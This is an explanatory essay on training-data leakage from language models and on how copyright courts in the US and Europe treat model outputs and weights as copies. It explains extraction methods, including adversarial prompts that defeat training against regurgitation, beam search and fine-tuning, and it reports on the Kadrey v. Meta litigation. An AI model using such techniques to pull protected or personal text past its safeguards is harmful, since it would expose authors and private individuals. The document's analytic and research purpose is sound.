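# Graded and threshold definitions of information leakage from trained models

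## What it means for a model to leak its training data

A machine-learning model leaks its training data when someone with access to the model, or only to its outputs, can learn more about that data than they could have without it. The gain can be large, since at least one language model will reproduce almost all of a novel from its opening words, or slight, such as a somewhat better than even guess about whether one patient's record was in a hospital's data. Judges and regulators usually have to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model contains a copy of the book or counts as anonymous under privacy law. Computer scientists usually report a number, such as the probability that the model will output a given passage. Courts now encounter both approaches, with more than one hundred pending lawsuits accusing generative AI of copyright infringement, according to Lemley and Cooper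 (2026) in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*.

### How a language model produces text

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in the training data. Given some starting text, called the prompt, the trained model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, the model divides the probability after "Harry" among "Potter", "Truman" and all the other tokens. Even the model's developers generally can't point to the place in the weights where a particular sentence is stored, as they could with a file on a disk.

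Software generates text by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the prompt and running the model again with the same weights. The rule for picking is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text, apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. Random decoding, or sampling, draws a token according to the probabilities, often from only the 40 or so most probable ones, so the same prompt can give different text on each run.

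The chance that sampling produces one particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

A passage's generation probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the ones before it, so it falls quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.99, the passage has probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, the probability is about 0.005, or roughly one run in 194. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give this second figure for scale, along with about 0.0027% for 100 tokens at 0.9 each. Most prose has a far lower probability, because several continuations are plausible at most points in a sentence. A long passage with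 a generation probability near one half is therefore very unusual.

Any claim about what a model "can" output depends on the decoding method and on the query budget, the number of attempts one assumes. If each of a passage's 50 tokens has probability 0.9, greedy decoding produces the passage every time, because each token is the model's top choice, while sampling produces it on average once in 194 runs. If one of those tokens instead has probability 0.45 and a rival token has 0.5, greedy decoding never produces the passage, but sampling still does, at half the earlier rate. Someone who samples 1,000 times from a prompt with a 0.005 chance of success has a better than 99% chance of seeing the passage at least once.

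### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization is a property of the weights. A model has memorized a training sequence if it gives that sequence a probability too high for general predictability to explain. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized sequence. Lemley and Cooper illustrate the difference with two novels in the training data of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, differing mostly in formatting and spelling. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* produced fluent prose in a similar style, including the names of characters that the prompt had not mentioned, but no passage that closely followed the book.

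Successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, so the second result doesn't show that the weights hold none of Kadrey's text. A different prompt or decoding method might extract some of it, and a model can encode a sequence that no practical prompt will recover.

Getting a model to output a text also doesn't prove that the model memorized it. When asked, a chatbot will repeat almost anything a user types, whether or not the text was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found a subtler version of this problem in a published technique that searches for a short, artificial prompt that makes a model emit a chosen sentence. The technique worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which earlier researchers had offered as a case of memorization. It also worked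 on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but to establish that, one has to compare the line with a matched control, meaning similar text that the model cannot have seen in training.

Membership inference instead aims to determine from the model whether a given record was in the training data. The model doesn't have to output any of the record's text; it may only assign the record a slightly higher probability than it would assign a fresh one. A record's presence can itself be the secret, for instance when the data set holds only patients of one clinic. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) calls this the stricter problem, because it requires telling all training data from all other data, while work on memorization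 looks for the subset that a model reproduces closely. Successful extraction, properly controlled, also establishes membership, but establishing membership doesn't show that a record can be extracted.

*TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy and memorization, treats all of these as comparisons between the probability that a model gives to some sensitive text and a reference value. On this account, extraction also depends on the prompt, the decoding method and the number of samples, but it adds no new quantity. This is a helpful mathematical simplification, but those three factors matter a great deal for law and policy because they determine who could get the text out and with how much effort.

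### A novel, a phone number and a laboratory procedure

When a model reproduces a novel, the author and publisher may lose a sale or a licence fee. How much they lose depends on how much text the model outputs and how closely it matches the original. A reader could use 304 pages of output in place of the book, but not fifty tokens. A few wrong words make no difference to a reader, so a definition of leakage suited to novels has to count near-verbatim text, which matches the original except for a small, stated number of changed tokens.

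A phone number with one wrong digit is somebody else's number. A single disclosure can be enough to harm the person who answers. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of openly published research models, and prompted the models with the text that came just before each item. Under greedy decoding, the largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%.

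Recovering a phone number by prompting a model with the text that precedes it is clear evidence of extraction, though someone who already has that text often has the number too. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes this case from two others, in which the prompt contains only information such as the person's name, or only a generic request to list phone numbers. Recovery from a name seems the most worrying for the person concerned, since a stalker or fraudster would try it.

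Complaints about chatbots giving out real phone numbers have become common enough to reach the press. In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight messages or calls from strangers between August and October. One wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. Another sent him her name, her photograph and a question about an intimate medical treatment, so she was harmed too. The sources Fernando could identify were mostly Google's Gemini Flash and, in one case, ChatGPT. Gizmodo (2026) relays journalist Eileen Guo's account of a similar case involving a software developer in Israel.

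Neither case establishes leakage from a trained model. Gizmodo describes the training-data origin as an assumption, and a chatbot may instead take a number from a web page it has just searched, or generate digits that happen to be someone's number. Fernando gets the calls whatever the source, but removing the number from the training data, or limiting what the weights retain, would address the cause only if the number came from that data.

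The third kind of content is hazardous knowledge. Suppose the training data include a working laboratory procedure for making a pathogen spread more easily. If the model outputs it to someone able and willing to use it, the victims are members of the public with no connection to the document, and its author loses nothing. The danger depends on the steps and quantities rather than the wording, so a paraphrase that gets them right is as dangerous as the original, and a nearly perfect copy with one wrong concentration may be useless. The procedure might also be scattered over several papers, none of them alarming alone, making it hard to say which record leaked. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosure per attempt may be tolerable when the concern is accidental disclosure to an ordinary user, but it offers little protection against someone who will keep trying, who is the main concern here.

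### Threshold and graded definitions

Under a threshold definition, leakage has either occurred or not. A graded definition measures how much leakage there is or could be. Both can apply to the same passage in the same model. The standard laboratory test prompts the model once with the text before the passage, decodes greedily and checks for an exact match, which gives a yes-or-no result. The graded alternative is to report the extraction probability, the chance that one attempt with a given prompt and sampling method produces a memorized sequence. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues put this chance at about 35% in the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, so extracting it would take fewer than three attempts on average. The smaller versions had also memorized the quotation but were less likely to produce it, a difference that is lost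 if the result is recorded only as "memorized".

The distinction between graded and threshold definitions is separate from the one between precise rules and vague standards. A speed limit is a bright-line rule, fixed exactly in advance, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is an open-ended standard, which leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. Under either, the driver has broken the law or has not. Similarly, a ban on outputs that repeat more than 50 consecutive tokens of a protected book would be a bright-line rule, while substantial similarity, the US copyright test of whether one work takes enough protected expression from another, is an open-ended standard. Both are threshold definitions, because even a judge who weighs many matters of degree has to rule one way or the other. Making a vague legal test more precise doesn't make it graded.

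Guarantees given in advance and findings made afterwards can each be either graded or yes-or-no. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model, is a graded guarantee because the limit is a number that the developer chooses. Keeping every copy and excerpt of a book out of the training data gives a yes-or-no guarantee that the model has not memorized it. Among findings, a measured extraction probability is graded, and a court's ruling that a model contains a copy is yes-or-no. A guarantee holds even against methods nobody has thought of yet, provided that its assumptions are true, whereas a finding reflects only the prompts and methods that somebody tried.

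A graded measure needs a cut-off before anyone can act on it. A judge can't decide whether to grant an injunction, or a company whether to release a model, from an extraction probability of 0.005 alone. Even a payment that rises with the probability needs a floor, if only to avoid charging for text that any fluent model would produce. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as extracted if its extraction probability was at least 0.1% per attempt. They chose this value to avoid false positives in a scientific claim, and they say a different one may suit copyright law, since a work that takes thousands of prompts to reproduce once may pose little practical risk.

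A model can memorize a passage that it would almost never generate in practice. Cooper and colleagues (2026) find that for some books, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be too probable to explain without memorization. At a thousand queries per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of sampling that passage. They therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if its probability exceeds what matched controls reach and it would almost certainly come out within a realistic number of queries. The first condition might be enough for someone who cares whether the weights contain a copy, but someone who cares about copies reaching users needs both.

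Even people who prefer graded measures must answer yes or no when they decide a case. The disagreements are over which quantity to measure, where to set the threshold, and what should happen when a model exceeds it. The consequences can matter most to the parties. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. If a set of weights counts as such a copy, a finding that might otherwise have led to a payment or an output filter could lead to the destruction of the model.

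## How copyright law decides that an output copies a work

Whether a model's weights can be a copy is a new question, and a German and an English court have already reached opposite answers. Courts have far more practice deciding whether one finished work copies another, and they can apply the same tests to a model's output. In the United States, those tests end in a yes or a no but have very few fixed cutoffs. For example, there is no number of words that anyone may safely take, although many people believe there is.

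### Copying and independent creation

To prove infringement in the US, a copyright owner must show that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of her work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, split the second requirement into two parts in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). The defendant must actually have copied the work, and the copying must have gone far enough to be unlawful.

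Actual copying concerns where the defendant's work came from. If two authors independently write the same poem, neither infringes. Plaintiffs seldom have a witness to the copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it, and that the two works share similarities coincidence wouldn't easily explain. Very strong similarities can make up for weak evidence of access. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, quote a well-known statement of this point from *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 Second Circuit appeals case against the songwriter Cole Porter.

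With a language model, access mostly depends on what the training data contained. That can be easier to establish than whether a songwriter once heard a tune, at least when the developer has to disclose its data. But access doesn't prove copying, because a model may output a stock phrase that it would have produced without the plaintiff's book. A matched control, meaning a similar model trained without the book, provides useful evidence. If the control produces the same phrase, judges would presumably treat this much like independent creation, although they developed that doctrine for human authors. The argument is much weaker when the output is several paragraphs of a novel.

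### Substantial similarity

Once the plaintiff has shown copying, the remaining question is whether the defendant took too much. The usual test is substantial similarity, though appeals courts apply it in different ways. The copy doesn't have to be exact. Lemley and Cooper cite a 1947 ruling that infringement includes copying with alterations meant to disguise it, and they conclude that near-verbatim outputs can infringe.

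The Ninth Circuit uses two tests, and the plaintiff has to pass both. Under the extrinsic test, the court filters out the unprotected parts of the plaintiff's work and objectively compares the rest with the defendant's work. A judge can sometimes decide this part before trial. Under the intrinsic test, jurors compare the works as ordinary reasonable observers, without expert help. In the Second Circuit, the classic question is whether the defendant took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that the taking was wrongful.

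*Sedlik* illustrates how little these tests constrain the result. The tattoo artist Kat Von D (Katherine Von Drachenberg) traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of the jazz musician Miles Davis, made a stencil from the tracing and tattooed the portrait on a friend's arm. The jurors examined the arm in person and found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph. In January 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict because the intrinsic test is for the jury to apply, but two of them joined a concurring opinion that called the test standardless.

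In June the court vacated that opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026). Sedlik's lawyer has since urged the judges to abandon the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*, so the test may not survive in its present form.

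The filtering step is important for language models because copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts, ideas, procedures and methods behind it. In *Baker v. Selden* (1880), the Supreme Court let a rival publish a book on much the same bookkeeping system as the plaintiff's, because the copyright covered the explanation of the system and not the system itself. Where an idea allows only a few sensible wordings, as with the rules of a simple sweepstake, courts may refuse to protect the wording too. Copyright doesn't protect style either, so an output does not infringe merely because it convincingly imitates Richard Kadrey's style.

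Copyright is therefore a poor tool for the other kinds of leakage. It doesn't protect facts such as phone numbers, and a paraphrased laboratory procedure copies none of the original author's expression.

### Copying too slight to count

Lawyers use *de minimis* for two kinds of copying that are too slight to infringe. One is copying a very small amount. The Beastie Boys looped six seconds of a flute recording. They had licensed the recording but not the underlying composition, from which the loop took three notes. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that an average audience wouldn't recognise the composer's work in so short a passage.

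The second is copying that the audience can hardly perceive. In *Sandoval v. New Line Cinema* (1998), the Second Circuit found no infringement where the film *Seven* showed a photographer's pictures in the background of a scene, out of focus and mostly obscured. A year earlier, it had rejected this defence for a television comedy that showed a poster for less than 27 seconds in total, because viewers could make out what the poster was.

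This second sense probably doesn't cover a passage that a model would output once in a thousand attempts, because the judges in those cases considered how visible the borrowed picture was to someone watching, not how many people watched. *Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services* (2021) supports this reading. A website operator had left a photograph on a server where hardly anyone would find it without the exact address, and the Ninth Circuit refused the *de minimis* defence because the operator had copied the whole picture. By analogy, an output that reproduces a full page of a novel probably isn't trivial, even if the model rarely produces it.

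### Three hundred words and eleven words

In 1979 *The Nation*, a political magazine, got hold of former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and ran a 2,250-word article drawn from them, including 300 to 400 of Ford's own words. *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000 for the right to print 7,500 words about Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. After *The Nation*'s article appeared, *Time* cancelled its own and refused to pay the second half of the fee.

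*The Nation* conceded that its verbatim quotations from Ford's memoirs would infringe unless fair use excused them. This defence permits some unauthorised copying, and judges applying it weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. The Second Circuit accepted the defence, partly because it considered 300 words insubstantial. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It agreed that the quotations were an insubstantial part of the manuscript, but found that they embodied Ford's distinctive expression and played a key role in the article. It also gave weight to the memoirs being unpublished. Both courts had counted roughly the same number of words, so the count can't have decided the case.

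In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that storing and printing an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article can be reproduction of part of a work, if the extract expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers for its clients' search words and printed each one with the five words on either side. The court said that an author's creation can lie in the choice, sequence and combination of words, but not in individual words. It left the Danish courts to decide whether Infopaq's extracts met the condition.

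The sample extract in the judgment only reports an expected sale of a telecommunications company, and it's hard to see much creativity in it. But the judges observed that many extracts from the same article could add up to long fragments. The same reasoning could apply to someone who pulls a book out of a model in short pieces.

The Danish Supreme Court eventually found infringement because the extracts would occasionally contain protected text. Fredenslund (2013), in *Denmark*, reports this outcome and adds that a Stockholm court had ruled for Infopaq in a similar dispute in 2008. Eleven words are therefore not a fixed threshold in Europe either, though copying that many may be enough to infringe, depending on which words they are.

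### The fifty-token finding in Kadrey v. Meta

A measured limit on how much text could be extracted from Meta's Llama models played a part in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training Llama on them. Meta didn't dispute that it had reproduced the books, and relied on fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria therefore had to decide whether fair use excused the copying done for training, but not whether any output was substantially similar to a book.

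Meta had trained its models not to repeat copyrighted text. Its expert used prompts designed to defeat that training and make the models regurgitate, but got no more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books from any of them. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests of the Llama model most prone to regurgitation. She accepted that the model couldn't reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

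The judge relied on these results under three of the four factors. They helped show that Llama was not a repackaging of the books. They made Meta's copying of every book in full less important, since so little of the text could reach the public. They also refuted the claim that people would read Llama's output instead of buying the books. Here the judge compared the case with Google Books, a search service that another court had found to be fair use even though users could see snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book, or 16,000 words of a 100,000-word novel.

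The ruling doesn't make fifty tokens a permitted amount. It binds only these thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought the plaintiffs might have done better with evidence that machine-written books would flood the market and displace sales of theirs. That harm doesn't depend on leakage, since the competing books need not contain any text from the originals.

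The finding is the length of the longest passage that two experts extracted with the prompts they tried on particular books and models. The 60% figure suggests that the models produced short passages quite reliably, but the judge relied on the passages' length, not their frequency. The later extraction of a *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B is a reason not to generalise from the finding, but it doesn't show that the finding was wrong, since J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff and the same procedure failed on Kadrey's own novel.

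### Measuring similarity in bits

Chhabria used a number as evidence within a legal test that has no number in it. Scheffler and colleagues, who are computer scientists, propose to make substantial similarity itself graded. They imagine two computer programs that each output the defendant's work. The plaintiff writes one, which may consult the original. The defendant writes the other, which may not. Both programs get certain background material for free, namely the unprotected parts of both works and any other relevant sources, such as books in the public domain. A program's cost is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, and the measure is the difference between the two costs:

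derivation similarity = cost without the original − cost with the original

The result is about zero if the original doesn't help produce the defendant's work, and close to the full effort of writing the work from scratch if the defendant simply copied. Counting running time discourages a party from submitting a tiny program that tries every possible text until it finds the right one.

Suppose the defendant's work is a 40-word passage and the original is a 100,000-word novel. Scheffler and colleagues cite Claude Shannon's estimate that an English word carries about 11.81 bits. A program without access to the novel has to contain the passage itself, which takes 40 × 11.81, or about 472 bits. If the passage is an exact copy, a program with access to the novel needs only the starting position (17 bits are enough to number 100,000 places) and the number of words to copy (6 bits). Each word the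 defendant changed adds about 18 bits, 6 to locate it and 12 to supply the replacement. The rest of the code and the running time should be about the same for both programs, so the table leaves them out.

| The defendant's 40 words | Bits without the novel | Bits with the novel | Derivation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 472 | 23 | 449 |
| Copy with four words changed | 472 | 94 | 378 |
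| Same idea in new words | 472 | 472 | 0 |

Derivation similarity has an advantage over counting matching words. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher's telephone directory had 1,309 entries identical to those in a local company's phone book, and the Supreme Court found no infringement because the names, numbers and alphabetical order weren't original. A word count would show extensive copying, but derivation similarity would be near zero because the listings are facts, which both programs are given.

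Most of the legal difficulty lies in deciding what goes into the background, and the parties have to agree on that before anyone can calculate anything. The lowest possible cost is uncomputable in general, so in practice the result depends on how good a program each side can write. For long works, a small amount of copying can be hard to detect when comparing two very large costs, so the plaintiff has to narrow the claim to the passages that matter. Scheffler and colleagues leave the cut-off to the courts.

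They also tested the framework on past cases, and it agreed with the rulings. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they took the courts' own findings about what was unprotected as inputs. The defendant also won all six cases they worked through, so the test doesn't show how high a score should count as infringement. Bits also seem unlikely to track importance in the way the *Harper & Row* decision requires. Three hundred words take about 3,500 bits whether they contain Ford's impressions of a disgraced Nixon or a description of the furniture.

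The framework covers only deterministic programs, whereas chatbots usually sample their output. An estimate of 11.81 bits per word is also too high for ordinary prose, because context makes many words predictable. A language model could supply a better estimate, but only if it had never seen the novel. Given a model that assigns each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, a program needs fewer than 8 bits to specify the passage. If the parties included such a model in the free background, the defendant's program would need very few bits to reproduce the novel, and the measured similarity would fall sharply. Near access-freeness, a formal guarantee designed for generative models, also depends on a comparison with a model trained without the work.

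### Where degree already counts

US judges already make judgments of degree in other parts of a copyright case. When deciding fair use, they consider how much the defendant took and how much the copying harms the market for the original, and how much copying they tolerate depends on its purpose. A measured extraction probability could be evidence on both questions, although the defence still succeeds or fails as a whole.

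Damages vary more directly. In *Harper & Row*, the trial court awarded $12,500, the sum that *Time* had withheld. Owners who registered their works in time can instead choose statutory damages, which normally run from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The range is the same whether a page or a whole book was copied, but the court chooses the figure within it.

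Injunctions are discretionary too. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts also follow in copyright, a winning plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy and that the injunction would be fair to both sides and consistent with the public interest. The district court in *Kadrey* observed that a defendant who loses on fair use will often have to pay for a licence and can then carry on. A judge could also find that one page of a chatbot's output infringes, award a modest sum and order the developer to block that page, while leaving the model in service.

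## Whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy

If a chatbot's output is the only infringing copy of a book, ordering the developer to block the page it reproduces may be enough. If the weights also contain a copy, the developer has already infringed by making the model, even if no user ever extracts a word of the book, unless a defence such as fair use applies. Two European courts ruled on whether weights can be a copy a week apart in November 2025.

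### The Munich and London rulings

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German songwriters. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found that simple prompts made ChatGPT output the lyrics, which OpenAI had used as training data. The judges considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and concluded that the weights contained them in reproducible form. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". The judges held that this covers a text that exists in the model only as probabilities, because a copy counts even if people need technical help to perceive it.

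OpenAI argued that its models contain no particular training text, only what they learned from the whole data set, and that users are responsible for what they prompt the chatbot to write. The court rejected both arguments. It also refused to apply the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, because retaining whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analysis.

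The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the weights available there. Under Getty's reading of the statute, it didn't need to show that the weights stored its photographs, only that training the model in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

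In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a downloadable file, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work. The evidence before her was that the weights don't directly store the pixels of the training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs, so they weren't an infringing copy.

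The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Munich judges had outputs that matched the lyrics, while the London judge had evidence that the model stored no images. Her finding does not establish a general fact about image models, since Lemley and Cooper note that other researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

Neither ruling is final. The Munich decision is under appeal, and according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

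### Like Company v. Google

The European Court of Justice could settle the meaning of "reproduction" for Germany and the rest of the EU. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian news publisher alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers. A Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about training.

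Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser on the case, recommended on 3 November that the judges leave the training questions unanswered (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considers them hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his other reason, which is that press publishers have a special right over the "online use" of their publications and he doesn't regard training as such a use.

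Szpunar discusses training anyway, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar thinks the exception for text and data mining usually permits training if the developer had lawful access to the works and didn't take them from obvious pirate sites. This is compatible with the Munich ruling, at least in principle, because an exception for copies made during training may not cover text that remains in the model afterwards.

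The questions he wants the Court to answer concern articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while composing a reply. He thinks this can infringe publishers' rights, but retrieved text hasn't leaked from the model's weights. According to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026), the opinion isn't binding, and the judges had not yet ruled when he delivered it. If they follow his advice, the EU will still have no binding answer on whether weights can be a copy.

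### What US law requires of a copy

No US court has decided whether a model's weights contain a copy. Some plaintiffs have argued more broadly that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, as a translation or film version is of a book. Judges have generally rejected this, and in *Kadrey* Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical". A derivative work must be substantially similar to the original's protected expression, and a model doesn't become similar to a book merely by training on it.

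By Lemley and Cooper's summary, the US Copyright Office reasoned in a 2025 report on AI training that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case in support. The reasoning also doesn't settle whether the weights contain a given novel, which is the point in dispute. Nobody doubts that weights are stable once they are on a disk.

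Lemley and Cooper offer the most careful analysis of that question under US law. (Lemley has represented defendants in several of the cases, including *Kadrey*.) They begin with fixation, the requirement that a copy embody the work in a material object stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a transitory period. Congress used the same definition for works that earn copyright and for copies that infringe it. An embodiment is fixed only if someone made it "by or under the authority of the author", so on a literal reading a pirated book isn't a copy. Judges have always ignored that literal reading, and Lemley and Cooper infer that the wording alone can't decide a new kind of case.

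A copy can store a work in any form. A novel stored on a hard disk as ones and zeros is a copy, and a compressed photograph is at least a partial copy even though compression discarded some detail. But the object has to store the work, not merely be able to generate it. Text that a computer assembles on the fly probably isn't a copy either, since two federal appeals courts have ruled that data kept in a buffer for a few seconds isn't fixed.

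When Congress defined a copy in 1976, it had in mind files that give the same result every time. A model's weights are as stable as any file, but the text they produce can vary from run to run. Lemley and Cooper therefore look for earlier cases in which something stable produced varying results.

### Gardens, video games and word processors

In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit held that a living garden is too changeable to be fixed, although a drawn plan for one could be. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far, because the planting and upkeep largely determine what grows. In their view, something can vary a little and still be fixed.

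Judges have treated the images in video games as fixed, even though the games vary with the player's choices, because many of the sights and sounds recur however the player moves the controls. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit went further. Micro Star sold new levels for a game, and the court held that the level files infringed even though they contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for which images to display and where. This suggests that instructions for producing protected material can infringe without including the material, although the images in this case did exist in fixed form in the original game.

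*No Man's Sky* is a closer parallel to a language model. Its software generates each planet, with some randomness, when a player arrives. No court has ruled on such a game, but Lemley and Cooper expect a judge would not regard unvisited planets as already fixed in the game.

Lemley and Cooper's last comparison is with Microsoft Word. A user can produce any novel with Word, but no one would say that Word contains every novel, because the user has to type the whole text. To retrieve everything in an ordinary file, the user only needs its name. For them, the key difference is how much information the user must put in to get the work out.

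Whether a model's weights are a copy of a book is a matter of degree, and the same model can be close to a full copy of one book and far from a copy of another. Llama 3.1 70B generated hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word when given only the novel's first sentence. For many other books, researchers can extract only isolated passages, often by supplying 50 tokens to get the next 50. Someone who could extract a book only in this way would have to supply half of it to get the other half.

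### Lemley and Cooper's functional test

Lemley and Cooper sort works by how easily their text can be extracted from a model. Because Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the first *Harry Potter* novel with the same result on every run, they think a court would probably find that its weights contain a copy, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for making one. They think the weights contain no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, as far as anyone can determine with current methods.

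The difficult cases are works whose text the model produces only occasionally, perhaps after hundreds or thousands of samples from the same prompt. For these, Lemley and Cooper picture the model as a huge decision tree that branches at every token. One path produces the passage from the book, while most of the others produce texts that nobody has written. If the passage were already in the model, every other text on the tree would be too, and the model would have to store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They think it makes more sense to say that the model creates each text when it generates it. On this view, the weights contain ingredients for the passage but not a copy of it, though a computer scientist would still say that the model had memorized it.

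They recognise a weakness in this argument. Suppose the passage has a probability of one in a thousand and each of the other 999 outputs has a probability of one in a hundred million. In another thousand samples, the passage will probably appear again, but the other outputs almost certainly won't.

Measuring the user's contribution in bits shows the difference between a model and Word more clearly. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a passage, the user has to supply about 10 bits beyond the prompt to get it. Typing a passage of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, into Word takes some 440 bits, at the 11.81 bits per word that Scheffler and colleagues used. Even a fluent model that has never seen the book would require 53 to 90 bits, based on the probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻²⁷ that Lemley and Cooper report for text from closely matched books published after the model's training.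 The comparison with Word therefore seems weak, because nearly all of the information in a passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance comes from the model.

Lemley and Cooper nevertheless tentatively conclude that courts will probably apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The answer can vary by model and book, so no general statement that models do or don't contain copies can be right.

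### How the extraction method changes the answer

One natural way to measure effort is to count attempts. A passage with an extraction probability of 0.1% takes 1,000 random samples on average, and about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By this measure the passage is hard to extract, but beam search, a deterministic method, may return it every time.

Beam search keeps several partial continuations of the prompt, extends each by one token, and discards all but the most probable. Suppose it keeps two. After the prompt, the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. Ten different tokens could follow A, each with a probability of 0.1, while B begins a memorized passage whose next token has a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding chooses A, so its two-token continuation has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. Beam search also keeps B,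 whose memorized continuation has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38, and ranks that continuation first.

Whether beam search finds a passage depends mainly on how probable it is compared with the alternatives. A passage with a probability of only 0.1% can still be far more probable than any other text of the same length. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that deterministic methods can often extract such text, and they count works that come out reliably in this way among those that a model probably copies. Their argument about the decision tree is meant for works on which beam search fails. But they illustrate it with a passage that takes 1,000 tries, and a judge can't tell from that number whether beam search would extract the work.

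The effort required also depends on who is trying. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run beam search, but a customer of a commercial chatbot usually can't choose the decoding method and may also have to get past filters. Since the legal question is about the weights, it seems more natural to measure the effort for someone who has them, but the test as stated doesn't settle this.

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts) produces an even harder case. Lemley and Cooper cite a study in which fine-tuning a model on some books made it possible to extract other books from its original training data. The information must have been in the original weights, because the new books didn't contain it. But the researchers had to alter the weights to extract it, and it's unclear whether that counts as little effort.

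Whether a model is judged to contain a copy can also change over time. A developer might release a model that contains no copy of a certain novel according to the best methods of 2026, then learn in 2028 that it does, although its weights have not changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that answers will change as extraction research advances. Such changes are awkward for a test of fixation, which is supposed to depend on how stably an object embodies a work.

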